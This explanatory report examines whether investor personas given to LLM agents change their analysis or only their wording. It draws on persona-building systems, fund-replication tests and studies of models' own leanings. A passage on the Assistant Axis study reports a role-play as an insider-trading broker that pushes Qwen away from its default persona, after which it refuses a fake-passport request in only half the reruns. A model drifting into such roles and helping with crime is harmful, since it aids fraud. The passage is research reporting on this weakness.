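# Do investment personas give LLM agents different views or only different wording?

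## Investment styles, persona agents and what would count as a different view

An investment persona is a description of an investor, such as "value investor", "short seller" or "Warren Buffett", that a developer gives to a large language model (LLM) so that it analyses companies as that investor would. More generally, giving a model an identity, role or method to keep to is called persona conditioning. Some developers use it to build whole research desks. *FundaPod* (Zhu, Zheng and Chen, 2026) describes a system whose user can "hire" a Warren Buffett, a Charlie Munger (Buffett's long-time partner) or a Ray Dalio (a hedge fund founder) and have each analyse the same company.

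People use several such agents in the hope that they will notice different things. But language models are very good at imitating how people talk, and a memo in Buffett's folksy voice may contain exactly the analysis the model would have produced without the persona. Distinguishing a different view from different wording requires a few terms from computing and investing.

### Agents, prompts, retrieval and memos

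A plain call to a language model takes in one text and returns another. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in steps. It calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, chooses the next step, and may keep a memory of earlier work. In FundaPod, ordinary programs fetch the filings and market data, and Zhu and colleagues reserve the agent's loop for open-ended judgement, including the persona's analysis. Because an agent can choose its next step, a persona could change which documents the agent opens as well as how it writes about them.

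The persona usually sits in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer writes and the model receives before the user's request. A persona can be a single sentence, such as "you are a short seller", an example given in *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026). It can also be a persona pack, a bundle of instructions, checklists, reference notes and an output format.

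Company reports are long, so many systems use retrieval, which passes the model only selected passages. Asaad and colleagues cut each filing into chunks of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with an 80-token overlap between neighbouring chunks. An embedding model turned each chunk into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. For each query, the system returned the eight chunks that matched best, so the model judged the company on roughly 3,200 tokens, or a few pages. A query about growth prospects and one about overdue bills can return different pages of the same filing.

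FundaPod's standard template for the final investment memo has a thesis (a one-paragraph argument for or against the shares), a description of the business, recent financial results, risks, catalysts (events that could move the price) and a list of sources. A useful thesis also includes the facts that would overturn it. In the sample memo on the chipmaker NVIDIA that Zhu and colleagues produced without an investor persona, those facts included a gross margin below 70% and a measurable slowdown in spending by the big cloud companies.

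### Four investment styles

An investment style is a method of choosing investments, with its own questions and its own criteria for being wrong.

Value investors try to pay less for a business than it is worth. The Buffett pack that Zhu and colleagues loaded into FundaPod has an eight-question filter. Does the investor understand the business, and will it last? Does it have a "moat" (a durable advantage over competitors), and can it raise its prices? Are the earnings of good quality, the debts safe, the managers honest and the price reasonable? The pack also lists four grounds for selling, which do not include a fall in the share price: a severely excessive price, the destruction of the moat, an integrity problem, or a much better use for the money.

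Growth investors look for companies that could become many times larger. Baillie Gifford's *Long Term Global Growth Philosophy and Process* sets out ten questions for every company. They start with whether sales can at least double in five years, which takes growth of about 15% a year, then turn to what happens after ten years. Later questions cover how the company could become worth five times as much and why the market has not realised this. The team worries less about today's price than a value investor would. Its members change their minds when the growth they expected fails to appear, and they consider missing a great company as serious a risk as owning a bad one. Baillie Gifford (2025) describes the questions as repeatable tests that its investors apply before investing and then "again and again over time".

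Momentum investors buy stocks whose prices have been rising. In a test that the investment firm Alpha Architect describes, researchers ranked stocks each month by their return over the past twelve months, excluding the most recent month, and bought the top fifth. An investor using this method doesn't need to know anything about a company's products and can sell a stock just because it drops in the ranking.

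Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. They ask whether reported profits arrive as cash, what the accounts leave out, which debts fall due soon, and what will make other investors notice any problems. Timing matters because borrowing shares costs money and potential losses are unlimited. Strong cash receipts or a successful refinancing would make a short seller reconsider. Short selling is a kind of trade, not a theory of what companies are worth, so a "short seller" persona is an instruction to look for overstatement.

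The four styles can lead to different responses to the same event. Suppose a share price falls by 30% with no news about the business. A value investor becomes more interested, and a momentum investor sells. A growth investor checks whether the ten-year case for the company has changed, and a short seller may close the position and take the profit. A persona that carries one of these styles should respond as that type of investor would, regardless of its wording.

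### Five ways in which two memos can differ

Two memos on the same company can differ in their wording, the questions they address, the evidence they use, the weight they give that evidence, and their conclusions.

Ostrey Pumps is an invented company. Its sales rose 12% last year to $400 million, and it made a pre-tax profit of $40 million. The stock market values it at $600 million, or 15 times that profit. Spare parts make up 70% of sales, and its pumps work only with its own parts. Customers' unpaid bills rose from $60 million to $95 million.

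One developer runs a "folksy" persona and a "formal" persona on this file:

> Folksy: A pump needs parts the way a horse needs oats, and these folks sell the oats. Fifteen times earnings is a fair price for customers who keep coming back. Buy.

> Formal: Recurring parts revenue, at 70% of sales, supports earnings visibility. The valuation of 15 times earnings is undemanding. Recommendation: Buy.

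Another developer runs a value persona and a short-seller persona on the same file, and asks both for plain prose:

> Value: Customers can't buy their parts elsewhere. Sales this steady are worth 20 times profit, or $800 million, and the market price is $600 million. Unpaid bills are up, probably because of large orders late in the year. I would buy, and sell if a rival starts making the parts.

> Short seller: Has the profit arrived as cash? Customers' unpaid bills rose 58% while sales rose 12%. If the bills had grown only as fast as sales, they would total $67 million, which is $28 million less than they do now. If customers never pay that $28 million, profit falls to $12 million and the shares cost 50 times that. I would sell short and close the position if the money arrives within two quarters.

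| | Folsky and formal | Value and short seller |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Very different | Much the same |
| Questions | The same: will customers return, and is the price fair? | Can customers leave? Has the profit arrived as cash? |
| Evidence used | The same: parts sales and price | Parts and price, against unpaid bills and sales growth |
| Weight | The same | Unpaid bills are a detail of timing in one memo and decisive in the other |
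| Conclusion | Buy in both | Buy, against sell short |

In practice, agents often differ in only some of these five ways. Two agents might ask different questions and both conclude "buy", which is still useful to the reader because their arguments would fail for different reasons. A short-seller persona might instead ask the same questions of the same passages and rate every company slightly lower. Its verdicts would differ, but the reader would learn only that the agent had been told to be pessimistic. When a memo omits a fact, the reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the agent never retrieved that fact or retrieved it and judged it unimportant. Asaad and colleagues therefore gave every persona the same passages in part of their experiment, so that any remaining difference had to come from how the agents read them.

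It seems reasonable to say that a persona gives an agent a different view, rather than only different wording, if it changes which questions the agent asks, what evidence it uses or how it weighs that evidence, in a way that fits the persona's investment style. Those changes should also be ones that would alter the conclusion for some companies but not for others.

The NVIDIA memos show how hard it can be to tell a different view from different wording. Zhu and colleagues produced a second memo from the same stored evidence, this time with the Buffett pack loaded. It ran to about 389 lines, compared with 39 for the first, and included calculations of return on invested capital. It concluded "Don't Buy" and gave a price of roughly $77 to $115 at which to reconsider the shares, which were then trading at $235. These differences suggest a change of method, but some of the memo only imitates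 Buffett's voice ("my six decades of investing"), and both memos list many of the same risks, including export controls, the cloud companies' own chips and whether developers will stay with NVIDIA's software. The extra length may also explain some of the added analysis, since a generic analyst told to write 389 lines might have calculated return on capital too. Zhu and colleagues maintain that their personas do more than make agents sound different, but they also state that they have not yet measured how well the personas differ, and they plan blind ratings by professional analysts.

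### Why a comparison needs a neutral baseline and repeat runs

Comparing two personas with each other doesn't show what the model would have done without them. That requires a neutral baseline, which is the same model given the same task and evidence but no investment persona. Suppose agents score Ostrey from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the value persona gives 0.40 while the growth persona gives 0.30. If the model gives 0.39 with no persona, the value persona has barely changed the score, even if its memo sounds like Warren Buffett. The baseline doesn't need to be correct to be useful. Asaad and colleagues use theirs as a fixed point for measuring movement, without claiming that the neutral score is the true one.

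Chance is the other complication. A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so an identical prompt can produce a different memo, and sometimes a different verdict, on every run. Suppose five runs of the value persona score Ostrey at 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.55. Two of those runs differ by 0.14 on average, more than the 0.10 gap between the value and growth personas. Someone who ran each persona only once could mistake this random variation for a disagreement between styles. Developers can make the model always pick the most likely token, as Asaad and colleagues did. That removes most of the variation, but commercial services do not always return identical text even then, and many products leave the randomness on.

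### One opinion in several voices

People consult several advisers because agreement between independent judges is evidence. Suppose that Ostrey is as likely to be a good purchase as a bad one, and that each of five analysts judges such cases correctly six times in ten. If all five judge independently and recommend buying, the chance that the purchase is good rises to about 88%. If all five recommendations repeat a single judgment, it stays at 60%. A user who reads five unanimous memos cannot tell which case applies. Five personas on one model also have more in common than human analysts, who share some blind spots but not an entire model.

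Real money is already invested this way. In September 2024 Intelligent Alpha, a start-up whose founder Doug Clinton was its only employee, opened the Intelligent Livermore exchange-traded fund, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as its "investment committee". Clinton told Fortune that such models can "pretend to be any investor", and that the fund drew on the letters, interviews and statements of investors including Buffett and the hedge fund managers Stanley Druckenmiller and David Tepper. In the launch statement, *Hello World* (2024), he called the product a "mini multi-manager fund" that mixed the perspectives of several great investors, and said the aim was to take inspiration from them, not to replicate them.

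In Intelligent Alpha's *Prospectus* (2024), a human analyst chooses famous investors by their track records, and a language model identifies four to six trading trends from their filings and public remarks. The analyst then writes one "Philosophy", which favours rising prices, strong company finances and strong economic trends. Three models from different companies receive similar instructions, and each builds a portfolio of 20 to 30 stocks. The analyst removes stocks that do not fit and combines the three portfolios, giving each a one-third weight. Unlike a multi-manager fund, where each manager runs a separate portfolio, this procedure combines the investors' ideas into one brief before any model builds its portfolio, so no agent argues Buffett's case against Druckenmiller's. Any remaining variety comes from differences between the three models.

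In *Why AI still can't replace Warren Buffett* (Quartz, August 2025), Clinton said the models could screen for low prices relative to earnings and for high profit margins, as Buffett does. But he said they lacked "taste", the ability to look at fifty companies that pass every screen and pick two.

The fund was called the Intelligent Livermore ETF (LIVR) until 29 September 2025 and is now the Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF (GPT), according to ETF Database (2026). Intelligent Alpha reported returns of 7.52% from the fund's opening to the end of June 2025 and 11.97% for the following six months. The fund has stayed small. Clinton had spoken of reaching $1 trillion across the firm's products, and Stock Analysis' *Intelligent Alpha Atlas ETF (GPT)* (2026) listed this one at $23.56 million on 22 September 2026, with 88 holdings. The returns do not show how many opinions the fund contains, since a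 fund can make or lose money with any number of them.

The holdings might show how much the three models' choices overlap, but Intelligent Alpha's *Semi-Annual Shareholder Report* gives only the merged list, which had 63 positions at the end of 2025. That total could come from three lists of 21 stocks with no overlap or three lists of 30 with a great deal of it. The weights are more suggestive. The prospectus calls for equal positions, about 1.6% each, yet the power company Vistra stood at 5.1%, roughly three times as much. One would expect this if all three models had chosen Vistra, though the weighting of themes and price movements since the last rebalancing could also explain it.

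## How an investment persona is built and loaded into an agent

Developers build investment personas in five main ways, which differ in how much of the investor's method the developer writes down. The shortest is a one-sentence role. A creed adds the investor's beliefs, some quotations and instructions on tone, and a persona pack adds checklists, calculations and rules. Some developers also write each investor's calculations as program code. Others fine-tune the model, training it further on examples so that the persona is stored in the model's weights instead of its prompt.

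| Form | What it can change in principle | What the model still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence role | Voice, plus whatever the model already associates with the label | The questions, the choice of evidence and the rules for deciding |
| Creed | Voice and general priorities, such as caution about debt | A way to turn those priorities into questions and numbers |
| Persona pack | Voice, questions, reading order, calculations and thresholds | Judgements that the calculations depend on, such as how long an advantage will last |
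| Scoring code | Which figures count and how they score, identically on every run | Usually the interpretation of the scores and the final signal |
| Fine-tuning | Anything that the training examples demonstrate | Anything that they leave out |

### Roles and creeds

A developer who writes only "you are a short seller" leaves the model to work out what short sellers look for. The model may have learned from its training text that they check whether profits arrive as cash. If so, that one sentence can change which questions the agent asks and even which documents it opens. Alternatively, the model may just adopt a suspicious tone. The developer can't inspect the method in advance because the prompt doesn't contain one.

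Longer persona files often combine instructions on how to speak with instructions on how to analyze a company. *warren buffett skill*, an undated sample file on a developer's personal site, requires the model to speak in the first person as Buffett, with folksy wisdom and baseball analogies such as the "fat pitch" (an opportunity too good to miss). The analogies can change only the wording, but the file also requires the model to estimate what the company is worth and compare that with its price, so the model has to consider value.

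### FundaPod's four steps from letters to agent

Persona distillation turns an investor's letters, interviews or holdings into a written specification that an agent can run. Zhu and colleagues divide the work into four steps, each of which leaves a file that a user can read and correct:

1. **Extract.** Letters, interviews, books and posts go in. FundaPod parses them into excerpts, style cues and rules of thumb, and indexes each item by the kind of judgement it supports, such as business quality, price or risk.
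2. **Generate.** A single call to a language model uses this material to fill in a fixed template, with fields for traits, investment rules, attitude to risk, preferred evidence and communication style. The result is a first-person description of the investor.
3. **Specify.** FundaPod compiles the description into a machine-readable specification. It contains the system prompts, resource limits and a contract that lists the data the persona needs and the outputs it produces.
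4. **Bundle.** The specification is combined with default workflows, industry coverage and settings to make a persona pack, which the system can schedule like any other task.

Zhu and colleagues fix the template's fields because the model's descriptions would otherwise emphasise different things for different investors. One might focus on Buffett's patience and another on Dalio's view of interest rates, leaving users no common basis for comparison. However, the template is likely to omit any habit that fits none of its fields. The answers also may not come from the source material. A model trained on a lot of text about Buffett could fill in most of his template without that material, so a little-known fund manager would be a harder test of the pipeline.

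FundaPod loads the persona pack only when it writes the memo, after gathering filings, prices and news and extracting the key figures. The persona can still affect what FundaPod gathers, because its contract lists the data it requires. The planning program reads this list and works backwards to find tools that supply the data, so a persona that requires earnings-call transcripts would cause FundaPod to look for them. Both runs behind the paired NVIDIA memos used the same stored evidence, so the personas could not have affected those memos in this way.

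Distillation takes minutes, whereas an expert might need hours to write a persona by hand. Zhu and colleagues accept that the distilled persona is approximate, expect users to edit it, and leave formal tests of its faithfulness to the real investor for later work. Their Buffett persona came from a public pack rather than this pipeline. They loaded the pack through an adapter, a program that checks an outside pack's declared inputs and outputs and registers the pack with the system.

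### Inside the public Buffett pack

The GitHub account agi-now publishes that pack, and skills.sh's *Buffett Investment Thinking System* reproduces its main instructions. The instructions open with "Not applying formulas — thinking the way he actually thinks", but they also include several formulas.

The model starts with the eight-question filter. Two "no" answers require a strong justification for continuing, and four mean it should reject the company. A "no" on whether the managers face problems honestly automatically rules the company out, however good everything else looks.

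One question is scored backwards. It asks whether a competitor could copy the company's main advantage with serious effort, so "yes" is the bad answer. A model that counted every "no" against the company would penalize it for having a moat. If the shares were also expensive, the company would have two marks against it instead of one, and the model would require a strong justification that the method doesn't call for. A capable model will probably detect the error, but an error like this could change verdicts without changing the persona's voice.

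What the model reads depends on the task. For a quick judgement, it needs only the filter. For a full analysis, it reads four reference files in order, on competitive advantage, management, financial measures and valuation, and opens files on risk and particular industries as needed. For a question about selling, it must read the risk file, which contains the four grounds for a sale. agi-now tells the model to read the files rather than rely on what it already knows. SourcePulse's *buffett-skills*, a catalogue entry for the pack, traces the files to 49 concept pages drawn from Buffett's letters and other public writings.

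The valuation rules leave less to interpretation. The pack's central measure is owner earnings, an estimate of the cash that a business could pay its owners:

*Owner earnings = net income + depreciation and amortisation − maintenance spending − increase in working capital*

Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that use no cash in the current year. Working capital is money tied up in running the business, including customers' unpaid bills.

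This formula can make a large difference for Ostrey Pumps, the invented company. Suppose its $40 million pre-tax profit leaves $30 million after tax, and that depreciation and maintenance spending cancel out. Customers' unpaid bills rose by $35 million, so owner earnings are minus $5 million. The value persona without the formula dismissed those bills as a matter of timing. A persona with the pack has to include them in the calculation, although the model could still treat most of the increase as temporary. If it counts only the $7 million increase that matches the growth in sales, owner earnings are $23 million.

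A second rule sets the discount that a buyer should demand, depending on how certain the valuation is:

| Certainty | Required discount to estimated value |
|---|---|
| Very high | 20–30% |
| Generally excellent | 30–40% |
| Some uncertainty | 40–50% |
| No reliable estimate possible | Do not invest |

If Ostrey is worth $800 million and the market price is $600 million, the discount is 25%. That is enough if the model rates its certainty "very high", but too little if it chooses "generally excellent". The pack specifies the arithmetic, but the verdict depends on which rating the model chooses.

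The output format is equally detailed. The memo must begin with a verdict and then state whether the company is inside Buffett's circle of competence, meaning the businesses he understands well enough to judge. It must list three to five key assumptions, assess the business and its managers, report the financial measures, give a value range and a buying price, name at most three risks and say what to monitor each quarter. The format explicitly requires Buffett's tone only in the closing assessment. A developer could delete that instruction and the opening lines about embodying Buffett and still keep nearly the whole method. Because the verdict comes first, a model that has not already worked through the analysis could commit to an answer and then write reasons to fit it.

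The description of SkillsCat's *Buffett Investment Thinking System* includes an instruction to load the pack whenever the conversation turns to investment analysis, even if the user has not mentioned Buffett. A developer who has installed the pack and asks for an ordinary memo may therefore get Buffett's checklist, so getting a neutral baseline also involves checking which packs are installed.

When a pack is this prescriptive, different questions in the memo are weak evidence of a different view. If the Buffett memo discusses pricing power and the baseline memo doesn't, the developer has learned only that the model follows instructions. The section on the circle of competence is similar evidence, because the format requires it. The developer still needs to examine how the model answers the questions and whether those answers lead to conclusions it would not have reached without the pack.

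Even a conclusion can come partly from the pack. In the NVIDIA memo, the model wrote that it could not reliably estimate the company's owner earnings over ten years, and the pack's rule for that situation is not to invest. "Don't Buy" therefore follows from the model's judgement and the pack's rule. It is harder to tell whether the persona also affected the judgement, since the same model might have been just as unsure without a persona.

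### Investors written as code

Program code can make an investor's calculations identical on every run. The open-source project ai-hedge-fund, which the developer virattt started in November 2024, combines such code with a language model. It had 45,579 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) by early February 2026. virattt describes it as educational, and it places no trades.

The project's earlier introduction, copied in ecosyste.ms' *An AI Hedge Fund Team*, lists 18 agents. Twelve represent named investors, including Buffett, Munger, the growth investor Cathie Wood and Michael Burry, known for betting against the US housing market. Four others analyse valuation, market sentiment, company accounts and price charts. A risk manager sets limits on position sizes, and a portfolio manager makes the final decision.

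The one-line descriptions would not distinguish all of these investors from one another. Buffett's agent "seeks wonderful companies at a fair price", and Munger's "only buys wonderful businesses at fair prices". Any disagreement between the two agents that isn't due to chance must come from their code or their longer prompts.

foxgem, in *Code Explanation* (2025), gives a walk-through of the code as it stood in March 2025, which foxgem produced with a software tool. Each investor agent first fetches financial figures, company news and records of share dealing by insiders. Ordinary functions then calculate ratios and trends. Buffett's agent, for example, has a function that analyses the company's accounts by his criteria. The results go to a language model, which returns a signal (bullish, bearish or neutral), a confidence level and its reasons.

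The programmed part determines the model's input, and the model usually determines the signal. foxgem gives no figure for how much each contributes, and the order of the steps doesn't show it. The model might simply repeat what the scores imply, in which case the calculation determines the investor's view and the model only explains it. The model might also override the scores, and then some of the disagreement between "Buffett" and "Wood" would come from its own assumptions about those two people. A developer could test this by recording the scores and final signals for a few hundred companies and counting how often the signal differs from what the scores imply. The same question applies to *GuruAgents* (2025), whose agents also imitate famous investors, because it combines prompts with financial tools and a fixed sequence of reasoning.

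virattt is now rebuilding the project. PyPI's *AI Hedge Fund*, the page for its 2.1.0 release, describes the investor agents as "alpha models", finance jargon for methods of finding investments that will beat the market. Users can plug them into a simulated fund and test them on past prices. That should make it easier to compare the agents' returns, but a return alone does not show whether the code or the model produced it.

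### Training a model on an investor's words

Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than a prompt does, but it doesn't necessarily teach the investor's method. FinLoRA's tutorial *Buffett Agent* fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to imitate Buffett, for less than $20. It cuts books, shareholder letters, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia pages and company filings into passages of about 300 words. It then uses another model, GPT-4o mini, to write three questions and answers from each passage, with Buffett replying in a "plain, folksy, and practical tone". This produced about 25,000 pairs.

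Around 60% of the training pairs came from the annual and quarterly filings of Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company. Only about a fifth came from shareholder letters and meeting transcripts, where Buffett explains himself at length. Much of the training material was therefore GPT-4o mini's imitation of how Buffett would talk about Berkshire's accounts.

On 501 test questions, the trained model's answers scored about 8.8% higher than the original model's on similarity to the reference answers. But the reference answers came from the same process as the training examples, so a model could raise its score by learning the tone. The makers also asked how executives should choose between reinvestment, acquisitions, share buybacks and dividends. The trained model gave a folksy reply about cash flow that left out acquisitions and dividends, while a custom version of ChatGPT that could consult Buffett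 documents covered all four choices. One question is weak evidence, but the makers themselves concluded that the training data focused too much on Buffett's tone and too little on his principles.

Zhu and colleagues expect fine-tuning on an investor's writings and interviews to produce a more faithful persona than the one they get from a single model call. This is plausible if the training examples show the investor making decisions. Fine-tuning is the deepest form of persona conditioning, but with examples like FinLoRA's it mostly taught the model the persona's voice.

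### Checking personas against real funds' trades

None of these methods tests whether the persona would act as the real investor does. In *Fund2Persona*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) make that test part of how they build the persona. They use filings that American funds have to publish. A prospectus states the fund's aims and attitude to risk, quarterly reports list its holdings, and shareholder reports contain the managers' explanations. The study covers 69 actively managed funds that invest in US shares.

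A language model writes the initial persona from the prospectus and the first list of holdings. The persona must describe the fund's beliefs, how it builds a portfolio, how it trades, how it responds to events and how much risk it accepts, without naming the fund or any company. A second model then uses the persona to replay past periods. It receives the fund's ten largest holdings, the returns on those shares and a summary of the news, and estimates how much of each holding the manager had at the end of the period. A scoring program measures the errors, and another model call uses them and the manager's published commentary to revise the persona. After two rounds, Park and colleagues choose whichever of the three versions did best on a separate period. The process takes 17 model calls and costs about eight cents per fund.

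The scoring has to separate trading from price movements, because a holding's share of the portfolio grows when its price rises faster than the others. The AdvisorShares Gerber Kawasaki fund had 3.68% of its money in the drug company Eli Lilly at the start of one period. Price movements alone would have raised that to 4.68%. The fund reported 7.19%, so the manager had actively added about 2.5 percentage points. (The persona predicted 7.29%, in an example that Park and colleagues picked to illustrate the arithmetic.) The score for a whole portfolio is

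*r = (D₀ − D₁) / D₀*

where *D₀* is the distance between the fund's reported weights and the weights it would have had with no trading, and *D₁* is the distance between the reported weights and the prediction. A positive score means that the persona came closer than an assumption of no trading would have.

For the final test, Park and colleagues fixed the personas and had the model predict portfolios from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, a period after its training data ended. They labelled each holding as an active increase, a hold or an active decrease. The table shows the share of correct labels and the average F1, which weights the three labels equally and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

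| Method | Correct labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's own refined persona | 44.1% | 0.410 |
| Assume no trading | 41.6% | 0.196 |
| Refined persona of a random other fund | 39.3% | 0.364 |
| Refined personas chosen to clash with the fund | 36.9% | 0.350 |
| The fund's own persona before refinement | 36.7% | 0.362 |
| Persona from the prospectus alone | 35.2% | 0.349 |
| No persona | 33.8% | 0.334 |

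The best persona gets only 2.5 percentage points more labels right than a baseline that always answers "hold", a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.25). This comparison is a little unfair to the persona because the baseline never identifies a purchase or a sale, as its low F1 shows. Still, the persona correctly identified only 31% of active increases and 32% of active decreases. Managers sold 30 of the 690 holdings completely, and the persona predicted none of these exits and labelled about 12 of them as increases.

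The fund's own refined persona scored 10.3 points higher than no persona, while a refined persona from another fund (the random persona) scored 5.5 points higher. The 4.8-point difference between them is specific to the fund and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Another fund's refined persona also scored higher than the right fund's persona before refinement. Much of what refinement adds seems to be information about how fund managers trade in general, as Park and colleagues also suggest.

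The published excerpts suggest that the personas may share a general tendency to trim holdings. Personas for a robotics fund, a semiconductor fund and a momentum fund all warn against adding to shares that have already risen a lot. When markets are volatile, the momentum persona cuts the holdings that "have run up the most". This is unusual for a momentum investor, though the real fund does limit position sizes. Managers in the test period actively reduced 36% of the holdings and increased only 23%, so a tendency to trim would have helped almost any persona.

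The test also includes only each fund's ten largest existing holdings, while the average fund reported 125 positions. An agent using a persona could accurately predict which positions a manager would trim but fail to predict which company the manager would buy next.

Park and colleagues compared explanations as well as trades. For each of 40 funds, a language model judge ranked five anonymous commentaries by how closely they matched the manager's real one, and was told to ignore style. The refined persona's commentary came first for 30% of the funds, against 17.5% for the model with no persona and 20% for a random pick. Its average rank was 2.45, slightly better than the 2.60 of the persona before refinement. Human raters chose the same winner as the judge 53% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

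A persona built only from a fund's prospectus beat having no persona by just 1.4 points, which should worry anyone who builds one from an investor's public statements. Buffett's letters contain far more reasoning than a prospectus, so a pack based on them may do better. Testing this would require comparing the agent's verdicts with Berkshire's purchases and sales after the model's training data ended, since the model may have memorized earlier ones.

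## What the model brings of its own and what a role instruction changes

Even without a persona, a model contains a good deal of information about companies and has its own leanings. A role instruction can influence the model only by changing its input text.

### How a role changes the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far:

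*P(next token | role, task, evidence, answer so far)*

Changing the role changes the probabilities of the model's next words. Suppose a model is analysing Ostrey Pumps, an invented company, and has written "The main question is whether". With no persona, it might continue with "customers" 40% of the time and "cash" 5% of the time. With "you are a short seller" in the system prompt, the probability of "cash" might rise to 50%, because short sellers in the model's training text often write about cash. Writing "cash" then makes a discussion of unpaid bills more likely. But if the model already gives one answer a probability of 99%, the role may make no visible difference.

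A role instruction changes the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it processes text, which researchers can measure. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same. "You are a short seller" can't supply the amount that Ostrey's customers owe, or an accounting test that the model never learned. A persona pack can supply such a test, because the pack is part of the text the model processes.

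### The default assistant inside the model

Developers train their models to answer as a helpful assistant, and a model keeps this identity unless someone assigns it another. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this identity in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, including consultant, gamer and ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers discarded answers in which the model did not play the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get the role's position in the model's internal space. They found the default assistant's position in the same way, from answers the model gave as itself.

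They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of positions varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and reviewer. The default assistant was very near the evaluators' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by a subtraction:

*Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the fully played roles*

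A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character at that moment.

"Analyst" was one of the five roles nearest the assistant end of the main direction in Gemma and Qwen, and so was "consultant" in Qwen and Llama. Telling Gemma or Qwen to be an analyst therefore moves it much less along that direction than telling it to be a pirate. The models also tended to keep their own identity in such roles. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

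A short distance on this axis doesn't mean the analysis is the same. The directions that separate personas explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, and much of the rest probably reflects what the answers are about. A short seller persona could be close to the default assistant and still ask different questions, while a Buffett persona full of baseball analogies might be further away and use the assistant's default method.

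The model's position also changes during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns without assigning the models a role. The models stayed near the default while helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The user's latest message strongly predicted the next answer's position. Technical questions, how-to requests and tasks with clear limits kept the models near the default.

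In one of their case studies, a user told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and its activations started far from the assistant end. Asking about the broker's background moved them further away. Requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, eventually brought them back to the normal range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request, for help with a fake passport, in half of the reruns.

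Company analysis is mostly technical requests, so an investment persona might also fade during a long job. But this was a single conversation, and the user set the role in the first message, not in a system prompt. Even if the character faded, a persona pack's checklist would stay in the text. Lu and colleagues tested no reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and none of the most capable commercial models.

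Part of the axis exists before assistant training. When the researchers pushed versions of Gemma and Llama without that training towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The "neutral" model therefore seems to have a character of its own, which may include attitudes to money.

### The investment leanings of a model without a persona

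In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave three models an investor questionnaire from the broker Charles Schwab. Two questions ask how long the person will invest, and five ask about risk, including how the person would react to a loss. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times in separate conversations. The default prompt told the model only to suppose that it was an individual investor, and the researchers then changed that line to assign different attitudes to risk. The table gives the average risk scores, where higher scores mean more tolerance of risk.

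| Assigned profile | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |

By default, GPT-4o's answers fit the profile of a moderately aggressive investor, and the other two models' answers fit that of a moderate one. Gemini's answers hardly varied across the 100 runs, while GPT-4o's varied the most. All three models' answers favored long-term investing, and only 7 of the 300 runs gave a period of five years or less.

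The "risk-neutral" instruction changed the models' default scores, lowering those of GPT-4o and Gemini by two to three points and raising Llama's by about two. The prompt also dropped the word "investor", which may explain some of the change. A developer who wants a neutral baseline should probably leave the persona out instead of asking for a neutral one.

All three models followed the assigned attitudes to risk, but this is a fairly easy test. A model told it is risk-averse hardly needs to change its analysis to say that it takes fewer risks than average. The investment period is more informative because the label does not specify it. GPT-4o's risk-seeker planned to invest for longer than its risk-averse investor, with average time scores of 17.78 and 12.31. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with a time score of 10 for the risk-seeker and 18 for the risk-averse investor. Since the same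 labels had opposite effects in the two models, some of what looks like the persona's view comes from the model's own associations.

Risk questionnaires do not show how a model judges a company. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested this with 427 well-known US stocks and six models. A seventh model wrote fictional arguments for buying and selling each stock, and every argument predicted a price change of 5%. The researchers gave each model equal numbers of arguments on both sides and made it choose "buy" or "sell". They repeated this ten times per stock, shuffling the arguments, and calculated a preference score:

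*preference = |buy decisions − sell decisions| / 10*

A score of 1 means the model made the same choice every time. A model choosing at random would average about 0.25, because ten coin tosses rarely split evenly.

DeepSeek-V3's average score was 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 showed almost no difference, at 0.43 and 0.40. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer large companies, and suggest that the training data contained more about them. However, the score ignores the direction of the choice, so ten sales count the same as ten purchases. It therefore shows that some models choose more consistently when the company is large, but not that they favour large companies. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence of favouritism in *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*. They found that seven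 models consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple shares.

Lee and colleagues also paired a momentum argument (the price trend will continue) with a contrarian one (it will reverse) in each trial, with each style supporting buying as often as selling. All six models chose the contrarian side more often, although the difference could be due to chance for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-24B. The gap was 40 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 68 for Qwen3-235B. A momentum persona on these models would have to overcome that leaning. A value persona may seem more faithful than it is, because the model already leans towards shares that have fallen. Personas on one model also share its leanings, which could contribute to persona collapse.

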